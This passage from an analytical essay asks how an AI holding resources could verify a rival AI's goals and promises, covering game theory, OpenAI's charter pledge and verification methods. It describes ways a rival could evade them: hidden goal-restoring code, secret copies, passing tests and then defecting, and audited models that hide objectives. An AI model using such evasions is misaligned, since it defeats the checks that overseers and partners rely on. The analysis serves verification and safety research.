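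The rival will cheat at the last stage because nothing follows it. The holder would then get a value of 7.5 from units that would be worth 10 if it kept them, so it won't release them. That makes the ninth stage the last, so the rival will cheat there instead, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. If both agents think this way, the holder never hands over anything. Making the stages smaller doesn't help, because one of them is still the last.

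The agents can avoid this unravelling if neither knows when the transfers will end. If there is always a 40% chance of another stage, the rival can expect two-thirds of a stage more. That is worth 6 common cures, exactly what it would gain by cheating, so at any higher chance it gains more by being honest. The unravelling also stops if the holder is more than 5/6 sure that the rival keeps promises for their own sake, because the holder will then release even the last 10 units.

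Handing over the units in stages works only if the holder would stop when the rival cheats. It would stop when *v* is a half. When *v* is 0.9, each stage is worth 13.5 to the holder even if the rival cheats, compared with 10 if the holder keeps the units. The rival knows this and can safely ignore its promise. As the two agents' goals get closer, the holder needs the promise less but is also less able to enforce it.

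Durable machines are harder to transfer in stages than hours of use, which run out. Each machine adds to the rival's power, as the fortress did, and at some point the rival may be able to seize the rest. The holder's threat to stop the transfer would then become ineffective well before the last stage.

The rival could act first instead, by producing 60 rare cures with 40 units of its own. But once the holder has those cures, it would rather keep its machines, worth 100 to it, than hand them over for 75, so the commitment problem only moves from the rival to the holder.

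### Deposits, vetoes, reputation and courts

If both agents trust an outsider, the rival can leave a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. Breaking the promise would gain the rival 60 common cures, which it could produce with 40 of its own units, so the deposit should be more than 40 units. The outsider must be able to tell whether the rival produced the rare cures, and must be strong enough to keep the deposit if the rival did not. Such an outsider may be hard to find when the rival is very capable.

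The holder could also keep a veto, such as a key that switches the machines off, but the threat to use it wouldn't be credible. If the rival starts producing only common cures, each unused unit is still worth 0.75 to the holder, and switching it off makes it worth nothing. A key that returned unused units would be better, because the holder would get 1 from each. But if *v* is above 2/3, the holder would not want to use that key either.

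A retained share of the output, such as the right to direct 40% of the rival's work, is only another promise unless somebody can enforce it. The agent could instead keep some of the machines, which needs no enforcement. But when *v* is a half, the agent does better by keeping each machine than by handing it over, so the argument for keeping some also supports keeping all of them.

Reputation can give the rival a reason to keep its promise if it expects to make similar deals with others. Losing one later deal worth 90 common cures would outweigh the 60 it gains by cheating. This works only if the others hear about the broken promise and the rival still needs them, which it may not if it has enough machines after the handover to manage alone.

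Courts can help enforce a promise if they can make the rival pay more than it gained by breaking it. This is easier with companies, which own property a court can reach, than with AI systems, which can't be sued. Programs that can read each other's source code might be able to make self-enforcing agreements, but each would have to verify the code the other was going to run.

Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. Suppose the rival binds itself to undo 50 of the holder's rare cures unless it receives the machines. Keeping the machines is now worth only 50 to the holder, so it hands them over and gets 75. If the rival had committed to a promise instead, the holder could have got 105.

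Hammond and colleagues also discuss commitments that turn out to be mistakes. If the rival has irrevocably assigned 40 units to a drug for the rare disease, and the drug proves dangerous, nobody can reassign those units. The agents could agree on exceptions, but a rival that wanted to escape its commitment could then claim that one applied.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The best-known promise of this kind in AI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI, which was in the holder's position, pledged to stop competing with and start assisting a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to AGI, because it worried about a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

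OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever explained the company's charter in TNW's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). He said there were established ways to build a strong technical laboratory, but hardly any precedent for an organisation that aimed to make the long-term effects of AI go well. OpenAI had consulted other institutions so that the principles would seem right to them too.

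OpenAI had little to give up when it made the promise. It was then a nonprofit with just over $1 billion in funding, according to TNW. By March 2026, investors valued its business at $852 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the company's restructuring. A promise to yield has the same weakness as a promise made to obtain a handover, because by the time it has to be kept, breaking it has become very profitable.

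OpenAI defined AGI in the charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it named nobody to judge whether a project met either description. That leaves OpenAI to decide, and it would have to give up its own business if it decided that a competitor qualified.

The trigger raises a similar difficulty, because a project that wants help has a reason to overstate its chance of success and OpenAI has a reason to understate it. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) proved that if training rewards an AI system both for reporting its confidence accurately and for winning approval to act, the system will inflate its reported confidence when its actual confidence falls just short of what approval requires. Companies don't learn in this way, but they face much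 the same incentive when an estimate determines who gets help.

The other project must also be on course to reach AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain cites an interview from August 2026 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that believes it is ahead will not think the condition applies. The charter also has no rule for choosing which competitor to assist if two qualify at once.

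OpenAI also did not specify what assistance meant. It could be advice on safety or the use of all its data centres. OpenAI might also want promises in return, such as continued spending on safety by the other project, but it would have little power to enforce them once it had stopped competing.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. It came closest to a handover in November 2023, days after its board dismissed Altman. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023), the board asked Dario Amodei, who runs its competitor Anthropic, to replace Altman and raised the possibility of merging the companies. Amodei declined both.

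The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* reports that the board approached Anthropic to recruit Amodei. When he refused, the board turned to executives from other companies. This suggests that the board was looking for a new leader and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

Participants disagree about what happened. About two years later, The Information reported that Sutskever had testified in a lawsuit that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about a merger. According to Marketing AI Institute, he said that the talks failed because of practical obstacles and that Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, had suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed his account. None of these reports connects the talks with the charter. A merger would also have put both companies' resources under one leadership, whereas the charter describes one project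 assisting another.

### What the promise now binds OpenAI to do

The charter used to have some legal force. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, under which the mission and the charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. In 2025, OpenAI planned to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI objected in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had misunderstood its "ongoing commitment to its founding principles".

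The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change that October, with conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter, which describes the principles it "will use" to carry out its mission. Delaware News (2025) reports a similar requirement that the company use those principles. Not For Private Gain's *November update* therefore counted the promise to assist a competitor among the surviving commitments.

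A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over the California agreement. It could easily tell whether the charter was on OpenAI's website. But before ordering the company to assist a competitor, it would have to decide what "value-aligned" means and whether the competitor was close to AGI. The agreement requires OpenAI's nonprofit parent to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, but has no such rule for changes to the charter.

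The nonprofit could enforce the promise from inside. It appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, so a large handover would probably require its consent. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two model releases, which is some evidence that the nonprofit uses its powers.

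The nonprofit's independence from OpenAI is limited, though. Not For Private Gain points out that nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board, and estimates its stake in the company at close to $200 billion. If OpenAI stopped competing, the nonprofit would probably lose much of that money, which it plans to spend on causes such as curing diseases.

### New principles in 2026

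On 26 April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise to step aside, as Desmarais noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, did not explain the omission, although he promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change.

He did give reasons that could justify it. He wants people broadly, rather than a handful of companies, to hold the power that AI brings, and helping the leading project could concentrate that power further. He also argues that OpenAI must be ready to revise its positions because the future is hard to predict, and that the company is a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. He still expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation would serve the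 charter's aim of avoiding a reckless race while letting OpenAI keep its own machines.

Another arrangement that depended on AGI seems to have ended the next day. Willison (2026), a software developer, traced the history of a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI.

The new principles did not formally replace the old ones. In June, a policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) described the company's work as guided by the five new principles, yet in September the charter was still on its website with the promise intact. Not For Private Gain argued that this promise distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company, and complained that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the promise. The campaign asked the company to say in its first annual mission report whether it remains committed to the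 promise and what it has done to prepare.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common safety standards. They preferred an industry in which many companies succeed to a race with one winner. They also noted that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. They did not mention the promise to assist a competitor.

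The disadvantage of pausing alone is a weak argument against keeping OpenAI's 2018 promise, because the promise applies only to a competitor that takes safety seriously. The preference for many successful companies is a stronger argument, because if OpenAI gave its resources to the leading project, one fewer independent laboratory would be left to compete with that project or check its work. But this was equally true when OpenAI made the promise. Until OpenAI explains what it would do, a competitor close to AGI would be unwise to count on its help.

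## How goals and promises could be verified

Unlike companies, programs can read each other's code, and this might let two agents rely on promises that would otherwise be worthless. The agent holding the resources would have to know that the code it has read is the code its rival will run, and work out from that code how the rival will behave. For AI systems built from neural networks, working out how the rival will behave is much harder than confirming which code it will run.

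### Agreements between programs that can read each other

In the example of the two agents whose goals only partly overlap, the holder values each rare cure at 1 and each common cure at a half. The rival values only common cures and gets 1.5 cures of either kind from each unit of computing power. This time the rival offers to spend 40 units of its own on the rare disease in exchange for the holder's 100 units, and both must act at the same time. Each cell shows the outcome's value to the holder first and to the rival second.

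| | Rival works on the rare disease | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder hands over** | 135, 150 | 105, 210 |
| **Holder keeps** | 160, 0 | 130, 60 |

If both keep the agreement, the rival produces 60 rare cures with its own units and 150 common ones with the holder's. The holder values all of these cures at 60 + 75 = 135. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by cheating whatever the other does, so they end up with 130 and 60.

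Suppose each agent sends a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before acting. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither agent could gain by replacing only its own program. Both agents could send a program with the rule "do your part if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise refuse", and both would then do their part. If the holder sent any other program, the rival's program would refuse, and the holder would get at most 130 instead of 135.

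This works only for exact copies. Two programs that follow the same rule but are written in different programming languages would refuse each other. A program could instead simulate the other to see what it does, but if each simulates the other, neither finishes.

*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, shows how different programs can cooperate. Its program FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. The proof has to follow from fixed axioms and rules that a computer can check. If those axioms and rules prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that won't cooperate in return, so no program can exploit it.

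When two such programs meet, each needs a proof about the other before doing its part, and it seems just as consistent for both to refuse. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles which outcome occurs. Let S be the statement "both agents do their part".

1. If S has a proof, each program can find in it a proof that the other will do its part, so each does its own. Anyone who has read both programs can therefore prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
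2. Logicians know how to write a sentence, L, that means "if L has a proof, then S is true".
3. Suppose L has a proof. A computer can check that proof, so there is also a proof that L has one. Combining this with L itself gives a proof of S, and by step 1, S is then true.
4. Step 3 proves that if L has a proof, S is true. But that is exactly what L means, so L now has a proof.
5. By step 3 again, S has a proof too. Both programs find it, and both do their part.

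LaVictoire and colleagues note that the result still holds if each program checks only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove a version with limited searches.

In a handover, the holder's rule might be "I hand over if you will use the machines as agreed". If the rival can wait to act until the machines arrive, the reasoning is not circular. The holder only has to prove that the rival's program, once it has the machines, will use the agreed share of them for the rare disease. Löb's theorem matters when each agent's action depends on the other's, as in the exchange above.

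LaVictoire and colleagues think FairBot is too generous because it cooperates even with programs that cooperate with everyone. They designed a second program, PrudentBot, that takes advantage of such programs but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. In the exchange above, PrudentBot would keep the holder's machines if the rival was going to work on the rare disease regardless. Two agents that fully share a goal don't need this refinement, since neither can gain at the other's expense.

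A holder's failure to find a proof that its rival will cooperate does not show that the rival is dishonest. Duclaux and colleagues paired a program that refuses unless it can prove the other will cooperate with one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will refuse. They showed that the first refuses and the second cooperates. A cautious holder could therefore keep its machines from a rival that was about to honour the agreement. They also found that proving that another program's search will fail may take a longer proof than that search would have covered, so the outcomes for some pairs of programs are still unknown.

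### What happens when language models read the code

These results concern programs a few lines long. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programmers could submit any program and every program could read its opponent's code. The three best entries ignored the code and played at random. Language models may be better at reading an opponent's code.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and the programs' names disguised, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models are probably more accurate,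 but a holder that needs to be 96% sure before it gives everything away could not have relied on these predictions alone.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. They told some agents to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code meant to mislead its reader, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. In a simulation where the more successful types spread, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their score always won.

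After the first round, the programs mostly stopped reading each other's code and responded to each other's past behavior instead. A permanent handover happens only once, so the holder has no such history to rely on.

Glass replaced code with plain English. Nine strategies, each written as a short document, took turns controlling a sum of money. A language model read both players' documents and decided whether the one in control would share the money or take it all. The player in control resembles a rival after a handover, since the other player can do nothing about the decision. Sharing with anyone who would share in return scored highest, at 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

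The judge's reading mattered most when two strategies each said they would share only if the other would. Both sharing and taking fit those instructions, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models agreed with the original judge on 97.5% and 96.3% of decisions, which is reassuring. But under the scoring rule, a strategy gained about five times as much when another player shared with it as it lost by sharing itself, so an honest agent would lose a lot if its partners misread it.

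In both experiments, the researchers ensured that each player's published code or document determined its moves. Without that guarantee, a rival that wants the holder's machines could publish code that would keep its promises and run something else.

### Proving which code is running

Tim Freeman proposed a way for an AI system to prove what code it runs. A rival that claims to run a certain program would let the holder watch the construction of a new machine, and both would check that the machine runs only that program. The rival would then transfer its resources to the new machine and shut itself down.

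Wei Dai pointed out that two agents could merge by the same procedure. They would build a joint successor, inspect it as they built it, and shut down after transferring their machines to it.

Either agent might be tempted to hold back its machines at the last moment. To prevent this, the agents can write the fallback into the successor's program. If the rival's units never arrive, the successor uses the holder's 100 units exactly as the holder would have. The holder still gets its 100 rare cures, so it loses nothing by transferring first. The rival can ask for the same protection.

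Dai conjectured that agents able to merge in this way could reach the same agreements as agents able to read each other's code. Readers who worked through the mathematics supported this for two players, and found that both methods can enforce any outcome that gives each agent at least what it could guarantee on its own. In the exchange above, the holder can guarantee 130 and the rival 60, so the outcome worth 135 to the holder and 150 to the rival qualifies. Many other outcomes also qualify, so the agents would still need to bargain over which one to choose, even with verification.

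Dai assumed that the technology for joint construction would exist. Even if it did, the holder would learn nothing about other machines by watching one being built, and the rival could keep a secret copy of itself running elsewhere. If the holder knows that the rival owns 200 units and that the agreed program needs 150, it could demand that the other 50 work on a puzzle whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. But the rival might have undeclared hardware or a faster way to solve the puzzle, and a much more capable rival is the most likely to find a faster way.

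Hardware attestation takes less effort and works on existing machines. Some chips contain a secret key that the software running on them cannot read. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs the hash with the key. The agent holding the resources can compare the signed hash with the hash of the program it inspected. Signing takes very little computing power, so most of the effort goes into designing and securing the chips.

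The holder has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. A rival has plenty of opportunity to extract the key from machines it physically possesses, and after a handover those include the holder's machines. Two agents with identical attested software could also behave differently if their instructions differ.

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, even if the owner keeps the model secret. The owner first publishes a hash of the model's weights and later proves that running those weights on a given input produced a given result. A proof that reveals nothing else is called a zero-knowledge proof. Fortune (2023) describes an early example by Daniel Kang, an academic in Illinois. Twitter had released the code that ranks posts but not the weights, partly because they contained private data, and Kang built a zero-knowledge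 proof to check the algorithm without them.

Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, because the owner has to express every step of the calculation in a form that can be proved. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a few important decisions, but it would use up much of the gain from a handover if the rival had to prove everything it did.

Spot checks take fewer resources. The rival records all its jobs, and the holder reruns a random sample in a secure room at the rival's data centre. Suppose the rival runs 10,000 jobs a day and diverts 5% of them to other purposes. If the holder reruns 100 jobs, it has about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing every diverted job. If the rival diverts only ten jobs a day, that chance rises to about 90%. Spot checks therefore suit agreements about the rival's overall use of time, such as spending 40% of it on the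 rare disease, but work badly against a single catastrophic act. They also help only if the holder can respond to what it finds.

### Why a model's weights do not reveal its goals

Even after verifying exactly which model the rival is running, the holder has only a list of billions of numbers. Unlike a handwritten chess program, which might contain a readable line awarding 9 points for a queen, a neural network has no line that specifies its goal. Training adjusts all these numbers together until the network's outputs earn high scores, and many different goals could earn the same scores. For example, the AI that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests behaved well throughout training.

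When someone can write down what an ordinary program should do, a proof that the program meets that specification can cover every possible input, which no amount of testing could do. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the success rate of AI systems at proving that existing code met its specification rose from 68% to 96% in one year. On the harder task of writing both the code and the proof from the specification alone, the systems succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, another language designed for such proofs.

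Researchers can sometimes turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. *Provably Safe AI* describes a small example in which researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to extract its procedure as a Python program, and then translated the program into the verification language Dafny to prove properties of it. This was possible because addition has an exact definition. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "uses the machines to cure as many people as the holder would want", and a large language model has learned far more than one procedure.

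The holder may be able to avoid the problem by verifying the software that schedules the rival's jobs. A scheduler is ordinary code, so a proof could establish that it always reserves 40 of the 100 units for jobs labelled as work on the rare disease. The rival's goals would then matter less. But the scheduler checks only the labels, so a rival that didn't care about the rare disease could fill the reserved time with useless calculations. The rival could also replace the scheduler, which is hard to prevent once the rival controls the machines.

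### Tests, audits and interpretability

Without proof of what the rival wants, the holder has to gather evidence, and the simplest kind is the rival's behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 models played a prisoner's dilemma against 13 fixed strategies. Anthropic's most advanced models always cooperated with an opponent that always cooperated, and cooperated much less with one that always defected. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated with any opponent. A holder could use such tests to check whether a rival returns cooperation or exploits it.

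However, small changes to a test can alter its result. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated almost every time in a prisoner's dilemma whose moves were named Cooperate and Defect. When the researchers renamed the moves Circle and Square and changed nothing else, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. A model that cooperates because of the word may not cooperate when the choice is whether to hand over its resources.

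Duclaux and colleagues proved a more general limit. Suppose each agent can replace any program it might send with one that looks the same to its partner but makes whichever move the agent prefers. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither agent acts at random are those they would reach if neither could see anything about the other. In the exchange above, they would be back at 130 and 60. Testing has the same weakness when the rival can tell a test from the real handover, because it can pass any number of small trials and then act as it prefers.

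Partial knowledge of another agent can be enough for cooperation if it bears on how that agent will act. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs that received incomplete information about each other. Each cooperated if its estimate of the chance that its opponent deserved cooperation was above a set threshold. When the threshold was 80% and the information concerned behaviour, full cooperation became possible once the information removed 48% of the programs' uncertainty about which program they faced. With a 50% threshold, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty cooperated only if they knew exactly which program they faced. These were small programs playing one game, so the figures don't carry over to real AI systems, but an agent that insists on certainty will probably never hand over anything.

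The more often a rival with other goals would pass a test, the less a pass should reassure the holder. Suppose the holder is 60% sure that the rival shares its goals and needs to be more than two-thirds sure to hand over its resources. If every rival with the right goals passes, and half of the others do too, a pass raises the holder's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%. If nine in ten of the others pass, the holder's confidence rises only to 62.5%, and it should keep its resources.

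An audit goes further than a test, because the auditors look for a goal that the model may be hiding. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever its automated graders tended to overrate, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without seeing its weights or training data. A holder should therefore ask for access to the rival's weights and training data before it agrees to a handover.

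Four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate. If auditors did catch three-quarters of rivals with hidden goals and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would raise the holder's confidence from 60% to 86%. That is above the 80% needed to justify a handover even if a rival with the wrong goals would prevent one cure with every unit. A rival more capable than its auditors would presumably be harder to catch.

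Interpretability research tries to read a model's goals and reasoning from its internal activity, which would help with a rival that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help agents reason about each other's behaviour, but say their theory needs much more work before it applies to large neural networks. Extracting a procedure for adding binary numbers is far easier than identifying a large model's goals. A holder can use interpretability tools to look for a reason to refuse a handover, but should be much slower to treat finding no problem as a reason to agree, particularly when the handover is permanent.

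### When silence gives an agent away

All these methods work better if the rival cooperates, and it may have to cooperate. Suppose four kinds of rival are equally common, and they would use 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the holder's machine time as the holder wants. Each can prove its own figure without losing anything, and the holder lends more machines to rivals with higher figures.

If every rival stayed silent, the holder would assume the average, 75%. The rivals at 90% and 80% can do better by disclosing their figures, so they will. A silent rival must then be at 70% or 60%, and the holder assumes 65%, which gives the rival at 70% a reason to disclose too. Only the rival at 60% has nothing to gain from disclosing, so the holder can infer that a silent rival is at 60%. Economists call this unravelling.

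A rival's failure to disclose its goals is weak evidence against it if disclosure is expensive or impossible. No rival built on a language model can yet prove what its goals are, so the holder learns little when one doesn't try. Refusing to let auditors see its weights is more suspicious, though the rival may have an honest reason, such as protecting private data or a trade secret.

Disclosure can also expose a weakness. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give the example of an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one that knows it is weak will destroy it, and one that doesn't know will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker ignores its announcements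 and always raids the fields. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the AI that cannot lie loses 50 on average and the one that can lie loses 20.

The holder and the rival could each share their code to prove their good intentions, but the code may contain a flaw that would let the other agent take their machines. Miller and colleagues suggest that both agents could submit their code to a program that reports only their goals. This would solve the problem if both agents trusted the program and it could identify their goals.

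An agent that can prove what code it runs before the other commits can also use the proof to demand most of the gain. In the exchange above, the rival could prove that it will spend 34 units on the rare disease and will never agree to more. The holder would get 130.5 by accepting and 130 by refusing, so it would accept, and nearly all the gain would go to the rival. A holder that cares about its share should settle its own terms before reading such a proof.

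### Agents that change their goals to be trusted

A rival whose goals give it a reason to break its promise could change those goals. Miller and colleagues argue that this may be rational when an agent expects that changing its goals would better serve its present ones, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

The rival that promised 60 rare cures and 90 common ones in return for the holder's machines meets these conditions if the holder can inspect it. The holder refuses because the rival would gain 60 common cures by breaking its word. Suppose the rival rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise counts as badly as losing 100 common cures. Once it has the machines, keeping the promise is worth 90 to it and breaking the promise is worth 150 − 100 = 50. This solves the commitment problem, because the holder can now safely hand over the machines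 without a court or a deposit. By the rival's original standards, the change has brought it 90 common cures that it could not have got otherwise.

If everyone knows that an AI can make such a change, they may distrust one that doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that people could cast on themselves before a trial or business negotiation so that they couldn't lie. Anyone who declined to cast it would look dishonest.

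The rival would serve its original goal even better if the holder falsely believed that the goal had changed. It might therefore hide code that restores the old goal after the handover. Miller and colleagues point out that the changed rival would not want this either, so it would spend some of its resources searching for anything its past self had planted. The holder would also have to inspect the rival for hidden code, and a rival able to rewrite its goals once can presumably do so again.

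Repeated goal changes can also go badly for the agent that makes them. In another of their examples, an AI that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that weights the two equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The first AI made two reasonable decisions, but it now opposes paperclips, which were all it originally wanted.

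An agent that has adopted a new goal can protect itself by refusing any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. But its partners would then trust it less, because part of it would still serve the old goal. A resource holder that wants a lasting guarantee should look for a rival that has given up the power to change its goals back, and must verify that it has.

The table compares what the holder could learn from each method.

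| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing code | The two agents' published programs are identical | That either agent is running its published program |
| Searching for a proof about the other program | The published program will act as agreed | That the agent is running it, or anything about a rival too complex for such proofs |
| Inspected joint construction | What the successor runs and which resources it has received | That neither agent has kept a secret copy or hidden machines |
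| Hardware attestation | Which software a chip loaded | That the chip is secure, or what the software will do |
| Cryptographic proof of a computation | A given model produced a given output from a given input | How the model will behave on other inputs |
| Random spot checks | The rival is probably not diverting a large share of its work | That it will never commit a rare but serious breach |
| Formal verification of ordinary software | The software meets a written specification | That the specification captures what the holder wants |
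| Behavioural tests | How the rival acts in the situations tested | How it acts when it knows the stakes are real |
| Audits and interpretability | Evidence for or against particular hidden goals | That no hidden goal remains |
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the rival can prove, and sometimes what its silence implies | Anything the rival has no means of proving |
| A change of goals | The rival has a reason of its own to keep its promise | That the change is genuine and will last |
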